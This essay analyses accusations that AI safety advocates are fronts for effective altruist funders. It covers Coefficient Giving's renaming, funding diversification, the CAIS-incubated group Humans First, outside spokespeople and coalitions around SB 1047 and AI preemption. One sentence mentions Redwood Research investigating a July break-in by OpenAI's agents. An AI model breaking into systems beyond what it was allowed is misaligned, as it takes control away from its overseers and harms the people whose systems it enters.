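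Most EA Forum commenters cared about how the name sounded. They called it nerdy and clunky, worried that most people don't know what a coefficient is, and tried out abbreviations like "CoGi". One complained that EA organisations change their names far too often, which is a fair point. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, is on its third name, and in August 2026 EA Funds replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. An opponent could easily present these changes as a movement trying to hide its past. An archive page headed *Coefficient Giving* records a joke from the blog Astral Codex Ten, that it must count as anonymous charity to build a great reputation and "then change your name so that nobody knows who you are anymore".

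The new name didn't end the association with Moskovitz. Reporters adopted it but often mentioned him alongside it. When the Resolution grant was announced in July 2026, Pirate Wires (2026) introduced Coefficient Giving as a funder launched largely with his wealth. In October Wang attacked it as "effective altruist Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic organization" without using the old name. Jacobin and InfluenceWatch give both names. These are only a few examples, and nobody has counted how often critics mentioned the tie before and after November 2025. But they suggest that critics hold a grantee's link to Moskovitz himself against it, which renaming the funder can't change.

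The announcement of the new name also named the couple and said that their giving would grow, so the renaming wasn't evasive. A grantee could still use the new name evasively, by listing just "Coefficient Giving" for readers who know only the old name. Adding the three words "formerly Open Philanthropy" would prevent this.

### Other sources and their drawbacks

New funding is harder to find than critics of the field tend to assume. Only six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving runs open calls on particular topics, but the other large funders mostly choose whom to approach.

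Funding from a foundation with no history in effective altruism is the clearest rebuttal to the label. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $20 million in 2026. The Schmidts are hard to portray as enemies of technology, and much of their other AI funding goes towards making AI more capable. An opponent would instead point out that Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google and has interests of his own. Buterin, whose money comes from cryptocurrency, is already in Weiss-Blatt's circle, so a new donor may also be labelled an effective altruist soon after starting to give.

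New donors can also be unreliable. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never materialised, and the promise no longer appears on the fund's website.

Taking money from European donors can create a different problem. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. That is about as good an answer to the single-donor charge as anyone has. But Astralis funds cooperation on AI safety with China, which an American group that took its money would have to explain to officials who say the United States is in a race with China.

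Government research money is more respectable. A programme run by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation offers American universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI. But such money doesn't help advocates much, because federal grantees may not spend it on lobbying, and a hostile administration can end a programme. The British government's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, has Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers, so researchers who apply there to avoid company money would still receive some.

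Funding from small donors and members is the hardest kind to attack, but it takes the longest to build. A group would need 20,000 people paying $50 a year to replace a $1 million grant, and EA's entire following is in the tens of thousands. If most of the group's members turned out to be effective altruists, the new funding would not answer the charge.

### Money from AI companies and their staff

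The largest new source is the wealth of the AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, on top of its co-founders' pledges. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the coming funding at $40 billion a year, depending on two companies listing their shares. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be seven times what Manifund's thirteen funders gave in 2025.

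An advocate who takes this money replaces the accusation of serving a billionaire's ideology with one of serving a company that wants to write its own rules. If the company is Anthropic, the old accusation remains. Torres regards Anthropic as an EA organisation and so expects the share sale to bring "billions and billions of dollars to EA". Williams, by contrast, objects that EA is too close to the AI industry, and an Anthropic grant gives both critics evidence.

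Groups that check AI companies may have the strongest reason to keep taking Moskovitz's money. Redwood Research, for example, relied on Coefficient Giving's money when it investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. If the OpenAI Foundation had been its main funder, the same findings would have been much easier to dismiss as a whitewash or, if they were harsh, as an attempt to get more money.

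Gifts from employees are less clear-cut than gifts from a company, because employees don't all think alike. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum ("Moloch" is slang there for a bad outcome that nobody intended), answers the objection that pharmaceutical workers often donate to critics of the industry. It argues that Anthropic's employees share friends, sources of information, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so their giving will converge enough to shape what critics can get funded, even if some of them fund the company's opponents. In a few years, grant records will show whether this prediction was right.

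A group with many donors is still at risk if their wealth all depends on AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One respondent mentioned an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied to AI too. If so, a group with five such donors could lose all of them in the same month. Its opponents could also say that its donors get richer when AI companies do well. That charge would be odd against people who want to slow those companies down, but damaging to a group that opposes a slowdown.

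In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that by default it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, so that their funding of AI policy stays independent. This is a serious step because they expect these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. It doesn't by itself settle questions about the money Moskovitz put into Anthropic early on.

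### When is "funded by" fair?

Suppose a policy group has an annual budget of $4 million, almost all of it from Coefficient Giving, and then spends two years looking for other donors.

| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $3.2 million (80%) | $2.4 million (40%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.6 million (15%) | $1.2 million (20%) |
| A foundation with no EA history | 0 | $0.9 million (15%) |
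| Government research grant | 0 | $0.6 million (10%) |
| Anthropic employees | 0 | $0.6 million (10%) |
| Members | $0.2 million (5%) | $0.3 million (5%) |
| Total | $4 million | $6 million |

Before the change, "funded by Coefficient Giving" is a fair description of the group, because it would close without that money. Afterwards the description is no longer fair if the threshold is half the budget. That threshold is sensible because a donor above it gives more than all the others combined. If the share is between about a quarter and a half, "its largest funder is Coefficient Giving" is accurate, and an accuser can't reasonably object to it. Wang's description of the Forecasting Research Institute as "majority-funded" is fair by this test, and Wang took it from the institute's own transparency page.

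But the 40% understates Moskovitz's influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the obvious alternative because it used to distribute only Tallinn's money, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round, or 46%. If the group's grant from that fund has the same mix, about $550,000 of it is his, which brings his share of the budget to 49%, counting all of Coefficient's money as his. Gifts from individual donors can also be hard to classify, because Coefficient Giving (2025) gives some donors lists of suggested grants, which they then make in their own names.

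The group managed this only because Coefficient cut its grant. If Coefficient had kept giving $3.2 million, funding from other sources would have had to quadruple, from $0.8 million to $3.2 million, just to bring Coefficient's share down to half.

Diversifying has also answered only part of the charge. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Anthropic employees together still supply 70% of the money, so critics can object to dependence on one network instead of one billionaire.

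Real groups rarely publish enough to show what share of their money comes from one funder. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, has raised $71 million in all. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million of that in 2025 and has made at least one further grant, so its share is 36% or more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the research group's backers as diverse and names five, including Coefficient Giving, which it identifies as "previously Open Philanthropy". It doesn't list how much each gave, so readers can't check how evenly the support is spread. Coefficient Giving's share could be a fifth or nine tenths. The other four include the AI Safety Fund, which the AI companies' own industry body supports, and a Georgetown think tank launched with Open Philanthropy's money.

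### "Increasingly just funding itself"

The left's fullest version of the accusation about a network came in November, in a Jacobin article by Jacob Davis. He reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, against about $150 million for global health. Effective altruists say they choose problems that are important, neglected and tractable (meaning that money can make progress on them). Davis argues that AI safety is not tractable, because nobody has a convincing technical route to safe AI, and not neglected, because a field that includes Anthropic has plenty of money. He says the grants mostly pay for conferences, fellowships and think tanks for the movement's own members.

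The argument about neglect is weak, because investors value Anthropic for the AI it builds and sells, while the thirteen funders' $566 million paid for work on making AI safe. Berger had argued the reverse about tractability in March. He wrote that more capable models had made safety experiments easier, so the constraints were now funding and talent, and Coefficient Giving had more than tripled its technical safety grants, from $46 million to $157 million. His argument explains why the money moved, but he is defending his own grants, and it doesn't show that the research will succeed.

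Davis has a stronger case about the network. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which had made 1,276 smaller grants by November. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund. The fifteen people choosing that round's grants included the head of the Long-Term Future Fund's successor and one of its advisers. Such overlap is common in small fields, where few people know the work well enough to judge it. It is also what "funding itself" means, and a group that relies on these funders should expect to be asked about it.

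Effective altruists don't seem to have published a prominent reply by early December. They could point out that $150 million is still a lot of money for global health, and that shares from the AI investments are now going to the Against Malaria Foundation, Davis's example of what the movement does well. In August the foundation received its largest grant yet from Coefficient Giving, but it came in shares, so its value depends on AI companies' share prices.

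## Putting outsiders forward as spokespeople

A group that can't find other funders can still find other people to speak for it. A conservative who distrusts effective altruists may listen to a Tea Party organiser, and a senator who ignores think tanks may take a call from a Nobel laureate. Listeners tend to trust someone on their own side. They also tend to believe someone who stands to lose by speaking, because self-interest wouldn't explain the person's words.

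Both effects depend on the listener believing the speaker came to the view freely. If an opponent can show that an AI safety group recruited or paid the speaker, the listener has a simpler explanation for the surprising message. A spokesperson put forward to avoid the effective altruist label can then become the best evidence for the astroturfing charge.

### What the experiments found

In *Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions Among Republicans* (2021), Pink, Chu and colleagues tested whether trusted speakers could persuade a reluctant audience. They showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the Covid vaccine by Republican politicians, an endorsement by Democratic politicians, or neutral material. People who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than the neutral group and 7% higher than people who saw the Democratic one.

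Goldberg and colleagues tested the idea in a real advertising campaign in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising* (2021). For a month they ran online videos aimed at Republican voters in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Republican congressman and a retired Air Force general. In a study of 1,600 people, Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-made and harmful rose by several percentage points.

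*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) is the classic test of speaking against one's own interest. Participants read arguments about the power of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he did at least as well as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

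In these studies nobody told the audience that a sponsor had arranged for the speaker to appear. Pfau, Haigh, Sims and Wigley (2007) found in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* that front groups with public-spirited names moved opinion the way their corporate sponsors wanted. Once people learned who was behind the groups, the gains faded and the sponsor's own reputation suffered. Walker and Le (2023) found in *Poisoning the Well* that people who read that a sponsor had secretly set up an advocacy group trusted both that group and other advocacy groups less.

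Hiding a sponsor can still sway opinion while the secret lasts. In *The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments written to look like the views of ordinary readers. The comments shifted opinions even among people they had warned beforehand. Only a warning that rebutted the specific arguments helped, and its effect was short-lived.

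None of these studies concerned AI, and the sponsors in the front-group research were companies with commercial interests. People might forgive a safety charity more readily than a company, or less readily because they expect better of it.

### How Humans First began

Humans First is the clearest case of an AI safety organisation looking for speakers outside its own circle. The idea came partly from Joe Allen, who worked on *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Allen objects above all to "transhumanism", the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that he was summing up his views as "Humans First" by May 2025. That summer, by his account, he began talking with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), about a new group.

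In January 2026, Zhang, the centre's managing director, and Arunim Agarwal, a special project associate there, incorporated a group in California that became Humans First. CAIS "incubated" the group, as NBC put it, and gave it a loan to be repaid from later donations.

The plan was for one organisation with a left wing and a right wing. CAIS staff asked people in the field who could lead the conservative half, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested Amy Kremer. Kremer, a Trump loyalist, had founded Women for Trump and helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. She was also an early promoter of the false claim that Barack Obama was born abroad. Steinhauser wanted her for her skill at getting ordinary people to turn up.

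Humans First went public at the end of February and held nine town halls in the first half of March. Spitfire News attended a town hall in a Manhattan church on 17 March. More than fifty people came, and the audience seemed to lean liberal. All three organisers who spoke had backgrounds on the left, while Allen sat in the back corner and didn't speak. A week or two earlier in Florida, he and Kremer, then the group's director of conservative coalitions, had been its public faces. So the organisers were already choosing speakers to suit the audience.

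Humans First called itself "a new grassroots movement" in its advertising for the Manhattan event and didn't mention CAIS. A notice for a town hall at Harvard six days earlier, on the site of Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, had almost the same phrase and didn't mention CAIS either. But when Spitfire's reporter asked about funding, an organiser said CAIS had incubated the group, which had since become independent.

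On 8 April Kremer published an op-ed in The Washington Times (2026) warning that the greatest threat to a political movement comes from people who "seek to co-opt the movement for their own ends". She meant technology billionaires, but opponents could easily quote the line against her, because an AI safety organisation had set up her own group and she didn't tell readers.

About a week later Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer as chair. Its left wing began to split off as a separate body, and Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, quit. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the joint version had been "a great idea" in theory, but that left and right use different words and work in different ways. In Transformer's view, attacks from people the president listens to also played a significant part. The two explanations fit together,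 since a conservative leader with progressive colleagues would have had more to explain to Trump's circle.

### Which accusations hold up

The attack came from Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier and advises Innovation Council Action, one of the groups Johnston found pushing the case against AI safety advocates. According to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, effective altruists built a fake movement to smuggle their agenda into the right. Sacks then quoted Schachtel on X. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* attributes the description of the group as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language" to Sacks, but the phrase appears word for word in Schachtel's article.

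Much of the article is accurate about who did what and unreliable about why.

| The Dossier's claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Two CAIS employees incorporated Humans First | Correct. Transformer gives the same names and their jobs |
| CAIS has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving | Plausible. Transformer counts over $10.5 million from late 2022 to early 2024 |
| The founders kept their role quiet | Partly right. The March notices leave CAIS out, but an organiser named it when a reporter asked |
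| The movement recruited Allen as a conservative face | Too simple. He had the slogan and wanted such a group before CAIS set one up. The claim fits Kremer better |
| Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the founding document | Misleading. They signed a different organisation's declaration |
| The group exists to censor | Unsupported. Its main national demand is safety testing |

The declaration came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced it on the institute's own website in March, so its origin was clear from the start. The Dossier treats the declaration and Humans First as one project, which makes Humans First look larger and more secretive than it was.

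On censorship, the group's letter to Trump in May asked him to require testing and government approval of systems that might help someone design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate markets. Schachtel could point instead to the Florida bill Humans First supported, which would stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission. Critics of that bill worry about age checks and digital identity, a reasonable privacy objection but very different from his claim that left-wing institutions would decide what AI may say.

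Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that a photo of Humans First protesters was AI-generated. Berrien had stronger evidence. In *Fake MAGA?*, written for the Daily Wire in June, he reported that the group organised through Action Network, a platform for progressive causes, and that one of its organisers had spent years in the climate group Sunrise Movement. Both facts are what you would expect of an organisation that had been half left-wing until April, but a conservative who first came across it in June had no way to know about that history.

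The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, made a broader accusation, telling the Examiner that effective altruists hire a few Republicans to look bipartisan while the staff, donors and policies stay Democratic. Its headline figure, $5.9 billion over six years, covers far more than AI. The accusation roughly describes how Humans First began, because CAIS staff created the group and then looked for a conservative. It fits the later organisation less well, since by the summer Kremer had hired six staff and advisers, many of them from Trump's campaigns or first administration.

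### Kremer's answer

In May, Kremer said of Moskovitz, "We have not taken any money from him," and told the Examiner that she didn't know who he was. She said he had given CAIS nothing for several years and that Humans First had already been spun out when she joined. She told Transformer that she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier.

The last part is easy to believe, since hardly any Americans had heard of it. But she went too far in saying there was "nothing further from the truth" than a link with effective altruists. One member of Humans First, a political conservative who wrote the EA Forum post *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, is an effective altruist.

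Her claim about money leaves out Humans First's loan from CAIS, which had received millions from Moskovitz's grantmaker. In the summer Kremer confirmed that the group hadn't repaid any of the loan yet and declined to say how much it was. Humans First also didn't answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. Nobody can say that Moskovitz's money paid for a particular rally, but anyone who heard only her first answer would have thought there was no connection.

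"Spun out" also leaves out relevant facts. Humans First was a separate legal entity from January, so she is technically right. But the two people who signed for it worked at CAIS, and CAIS staff were consulting others about who should lead its conservative half. A reply counts as evasive here if it omits a relevant fact that outsiders can check. By that test, her answer in May was evasive even if every sentence in it was true.

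She could have given a full answer without doing much damage: "People at the Center for AI Safety started this group and lent it money. They asked me to run the conservative side, and now I run all of it. We're paying the loan back, and here is how much is left." Conservatives who dislike Moskovitz would still have disliked it, but Schachtel would have had nothing hidden to report.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

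No one polled the group's supporters before and after the reports, so the evidence comes from what people did. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed the group's letter on 18 May, the day the Examiner's article appeared. They must have agreed to sign before the article came out, though Schachtel's accusations were already circulating. None seems to have withdrawn publicly.

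In June the group had rallies planned in at least 13 places across five states, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). By 18 July, after the Daily Wire and NBC had described the group's mixed origins, there were 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). The disclosures didn't stop people from turning up.

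That growth reflects concern about data centres more than support for Kremer, however. At a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people from both parties and neither, and nobody interviewed knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, a local organiser, learned that day from a journalist about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. Some progressives had written to her beforehand because they feared what else the group stood for. In *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, Steidler had to drive nearly an hour from the country's densest cluster of data centres to find a protest, and judged that the group was at best off to a slow start.

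In YouGov's polling, the share of conservatives who worry about extinction had not risen after half a year of warnings from Kremer and Bannon. This is weak evidence against using outsiders as spokespeople, because a small group that spent its summer on data centres could hardly have shifted that share.

There is little evidence of how this has worked with legislators. Florida's House speaker refused to give the children's chatbot bill a vote in March, before anyone had attacked the group's origins, so the effective altruist label can't have been the cause. Kremer was still meeting members of Congress in late July. Humans First's *The People's AI Townhall* promised an evening with members of Congress in Washington without naming any. Trump signed a pared-back order on AI oversight, and Kremer called it a win, but the White House was already discussing several options for tighter rules when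 her letter arrived.

The effect on reporters is the easiest to judge, and the reports about Humans First's origins had little effect on how they described the group. On 18 May the Washington Examiner asked whether Kremer was the face of someone else's movement. Its news story on her letter, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, called Humans First a "conservative group", and so did its July preview, *What to know about upcoming national day of protest against data centers*. Reuters went further and said Kremer had co-founded the group, which is wrong on Transformer's account. In October, Gold (2026) still called the group conservative in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

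The tactic worked in the sense that news desks accepted the chair's description of the group. But Schachtel, Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen already opposed AI regulation, and the tactic gave them a true story to tell. The people most likely to act on that story work in or near the White House, and there is no public record of what they concluded.

### Scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are much harder to describe as products of any movement. They did the neural network research that made them famous long before effective altruism existed, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Hinton later won a Nobel prize. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Both men are warning about their own life's work, so they come close to arguing against their own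 interests.

Opponents therefore attack their judgment. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, but radiologists are still in demand. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and has the same expertise, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "complete B.S." A legislator who wants to ignore Hinton can cite LeCun. Critics on the left ask why Hinton didn't speak up when Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models.

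Bengio is easier to criticize over funding. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025 to build safer AI, started with about $30 million from donors who included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. It makes little sense to argue that the money bought his opinion, since he was warning about AI two years earlier. But an advocate who introduces him as a scientist with no ties to the movement would be wrong, and critics could check. It would be accurate, and nearly as persuasive, to say that he reached his view first and the movement funded him afterwards.

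The scientists also have limitations unrelated to the effective altruist label. They can say that a danger is real, but a Republican in Georgia has no more reason to share their politics than an effective altruist's, and a Nobel prize doesn't help a senator understand what is in a bill.

### People who quit the labs

Former employees know things that Hinton doesn't, because they have recently seen how the companies make decisions. Jacob Coxon's resignation also reached far more people than any earlier one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports more than 100 million views for Coxon, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

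Seniority and expertise don't explain who reached the most people, since Leike, who had led a large safety team at OpenAI, would have ranked higher. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing. Polls showed opinion on data centres turning from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, so Coxon's audience was already angry with the industry. He also suggests a cascade, in which people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Advocates who conclude from what happened in September that people who resign make the best messengers may be basing their plans on luck.

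Coxon had an advantage that didn't depend on luck, because colleagues could check what he said. Joe Benton, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", and Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team there, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". The exchange had nothing to do with effective altruism or, for a few days, with anyone's donors.

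The objections to using former employees as spokespeople are stronger than they first appear. They helped to build what they now condemn. They may hold shares in a company whose rivals new rules would hurt, and reporters will want to know about that. Some go to competitors, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic, and he has since given money to a super PAC in Public First Action's network. Trump called the whole group "leakers". On the left, Spitfire News mentions a theory that the predictions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are reverse psychology, meant to lobby the government into letting big AI companies do whatever it takes to prevent extinction. People could suspect former lab employees of the same motive.

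An insider's authority is also limited. Coxon could report what two companies were doing and what his colleagues feared, but his view of when AI might threaten human life is a forecast. Working inside a lab for three years doesn't make him much better at forecasting than the colleagues who stayed.

### Recruit, or support someone who already agrees

CAIS staff created a new organisation and filled its posts, though CAIS could have supported Allen, who was already making his case to Bannon's audience, or given Kremer's existing network a publicly announced grant. Creating an organisation gives the sponsor a say in who first leads it and what it first asks for, but it also leaves public records. Anyone who looked up Humans First in California's corporate register would find two people whose employer was easy to identify online, so exposure was close to certain.

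A sponsor gives up some control when it supports someone with an existing following, though CAIS lost much of its control anyway. Allen never believed that AI would destroy everyone and calls those who do "doomers". Under Kremer the group turned to data centres, which annoy people for reasons such as noise and electricity bills, and in October it proposed visa restrictions. Neither would do much to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. A speaker whom the sponsor could keep on message would be the puppet that opponents describe, so a sponsor that wants a genuine spokesperson has to accept some drift from its message.

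It may also reflect what the public wants. The Seismic Foundation, which applies marketing to AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. A conservative spokesperson will tend to talk about the issues that matter to the conservatives who trust them.

Stating the origin at launch is the easiest of these choices, and two other projects made it. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge for an international slowdown, uses popular YouTubers as spokespeople, with a notice just below the sign-up form that CAIS will deliver the signatures to lawmakers. Some visitors won't read that far, but nobody can claim to have uncovered CAIS's role. Humans in Control, a campaign Vael Gates founded in January 2026, passed in August to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org. The public announcement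 on the EA Forum also invited readers to donate and volunteer. An opponent could correctly quote that invitation as proof of an EA link, but could hardly call the link hidden.

The industry's side has done worse than leave out a founder. Obsolete describes how reporters connected Build American AI to two X accounts that pretended to be enemies. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posed as an AI safety activist and posted violent threats. Kremer is a real person who says what she believes, and she would keep saying it even if CAIS called in its loan. Advocates can fairly make that comparison as long as they have already told people about the loan.

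## Building coalitions with groups that have their own members

An AI safety organisation can ask an existing group, such as a union or a church network, to support a particular bill instead of creating a new group, as the Center for AI Safety did with Humans First. Groups like these had members and money before anyone asked them about AI, and they can say no. That distinguishes a coalition from a front, which exists mainly to speak for its sponsor and has no practical way to refuse.

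Three checks do fairly well at distinguishing independent groups from those that follow their sponsors: how old the group is and what it did before AI safety donors took an interest, what share of its budget comes from those donors, and whether it has ever taken a public position that its AI safety allies disliked. The last is the most telling, because a group that depends on a sponsor rarely embarrasses it. But none is conclusive alone, since a new group can be sincere and an old one can change its position for a large grant.

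An umbrella group needs checking member by member. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. The umbrella itself is new, which counts against it, and its funding may too, because one of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Many of its members may do much better. The coalition also advertises campaigns built on "messaging proven to move people from concern to action", which an opponent would readily quote against it.

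### Actors and women's groups behind SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it, which gave opponents an obvious link to effective altruism. By September the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, and a different set of supporters began writing to him.

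The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published letters from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the women's group Fund Her. More than 120 actors and producers signed another letter, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. The signatories included J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and the union's president and chief negotiator, according to Government Technology. A parents' group also wrote a letter.

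SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 performers and broadcasters, and easily passes the checks on age and money. It also had its own reasons to care about AI. In 2019 it urged Newsom to sign a law against sexually explicit deepfakes, as Variety's *SAG-AFTRA Urges Gavin Newsom to Sign Law Punishing ‘Deep Fake’ Videos* (2019) reported. In 2024 it was pressing for limits on digital copies of performers.

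The actors' letter stated the bill's purpose without softening it. Its signatories wrote that "grave threats from AI used to be the stuff of science fiction", and that many leading engineers took those threats seriously even if "billionaire opponents" did not. This was a good answer to the charge of fringe beliefs, and it turned the charge about rich donors against the bill's opponents. But actors are not experts on AI, so the signatories had to rely on the engineers' authority.

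That September, Newsom signed the AI bills the union had sought for its own members, then at the end of the month vetoed SB 1047, which the union had supported on behalf of its allies. The union doesn't seem to have won any concessions in the text of SB 1047, so it lost little from the veto. Having its own agenda makes a partner more credible, but it also lets a governor satisfy that partner without giving its allies what they want.

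### The moratorium vote, July 2025

Preemption means a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Republican leaders put a version of it in President Trump's tax and spending bill, and later changed it so that only states that held off regulating AI could get certain federal subsidies. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China.

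Opposition to the moratorium on state AI enforcement was widespread. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. StateScoop reports a group of more than 260 state legislators, and the association of state technology officials also objected. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a letter from parents whose children had died because of online harms. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

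Over the last weekend in June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. The exemptions covered Blackburn's main concerns, children and Tennessee's musicians, whose voices the state's ELVIS Act protects from AI imitation.

| Opponent of the ban | What it wanted to protect | What the compromise offered |
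|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups and parents | State laws on harm to children online | An exemption with a catch |
| Country musicians and their senator | The ELVIS Act | An exemption with the same catch |
| Republican governors, state legislators and attorneys general | Their power to pass and enforce AI laws | A shorter ban |
| AI safety advocates | State rules for the most capable models | A shorter ban, with no exemption |

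But even an exempted law could be blocked if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that this wording might cause many lawsuits. Child-safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans protested, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports, and Blackburn withdrew her support, saying there were "problems with the language". That Monday night, she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 soon after four the next morning, with Cruz voting in favor.

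This is the biggest win for any coalition that included AI safety advocates, and it almost didn't happen. The compromise would have given Blackburn most of what she wanted and frozen state rules on catastrophic risk for five years. It collapsed because her allies thought the exemptions wouldn't work. If Cruz had drafted them better, AI safety advocates might well have been almost alone in opposing the deal.

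### Preemption after the vote

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. Conservatives influenced it too. Raw Story reports that the White House revised an order that year after a backlash from Trump's supporters. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) credits the privacy organisation EPIC with contesting every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing the laws he had warned them against.

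On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published draft AI legislation that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 10 June, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that if Congress blocked state AI laws, the White House would support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses.

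This was Cruz's compromise on a larger scale. Blackburn had championed both acts, and SAG-AFTRA had long backed NO FAKES. Officials were offering the advocates' most useful partners the laws those partners most wanted, in return for a ban that would hurt the advocates.

The partners don't seem to have accepted in time to settle the matter. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (29 November 2026) said that tech companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut. Congress was by then considering a federal "floor", a minimum that states could exceed, which would suit AI safety advocates much better than a ban on state laws.

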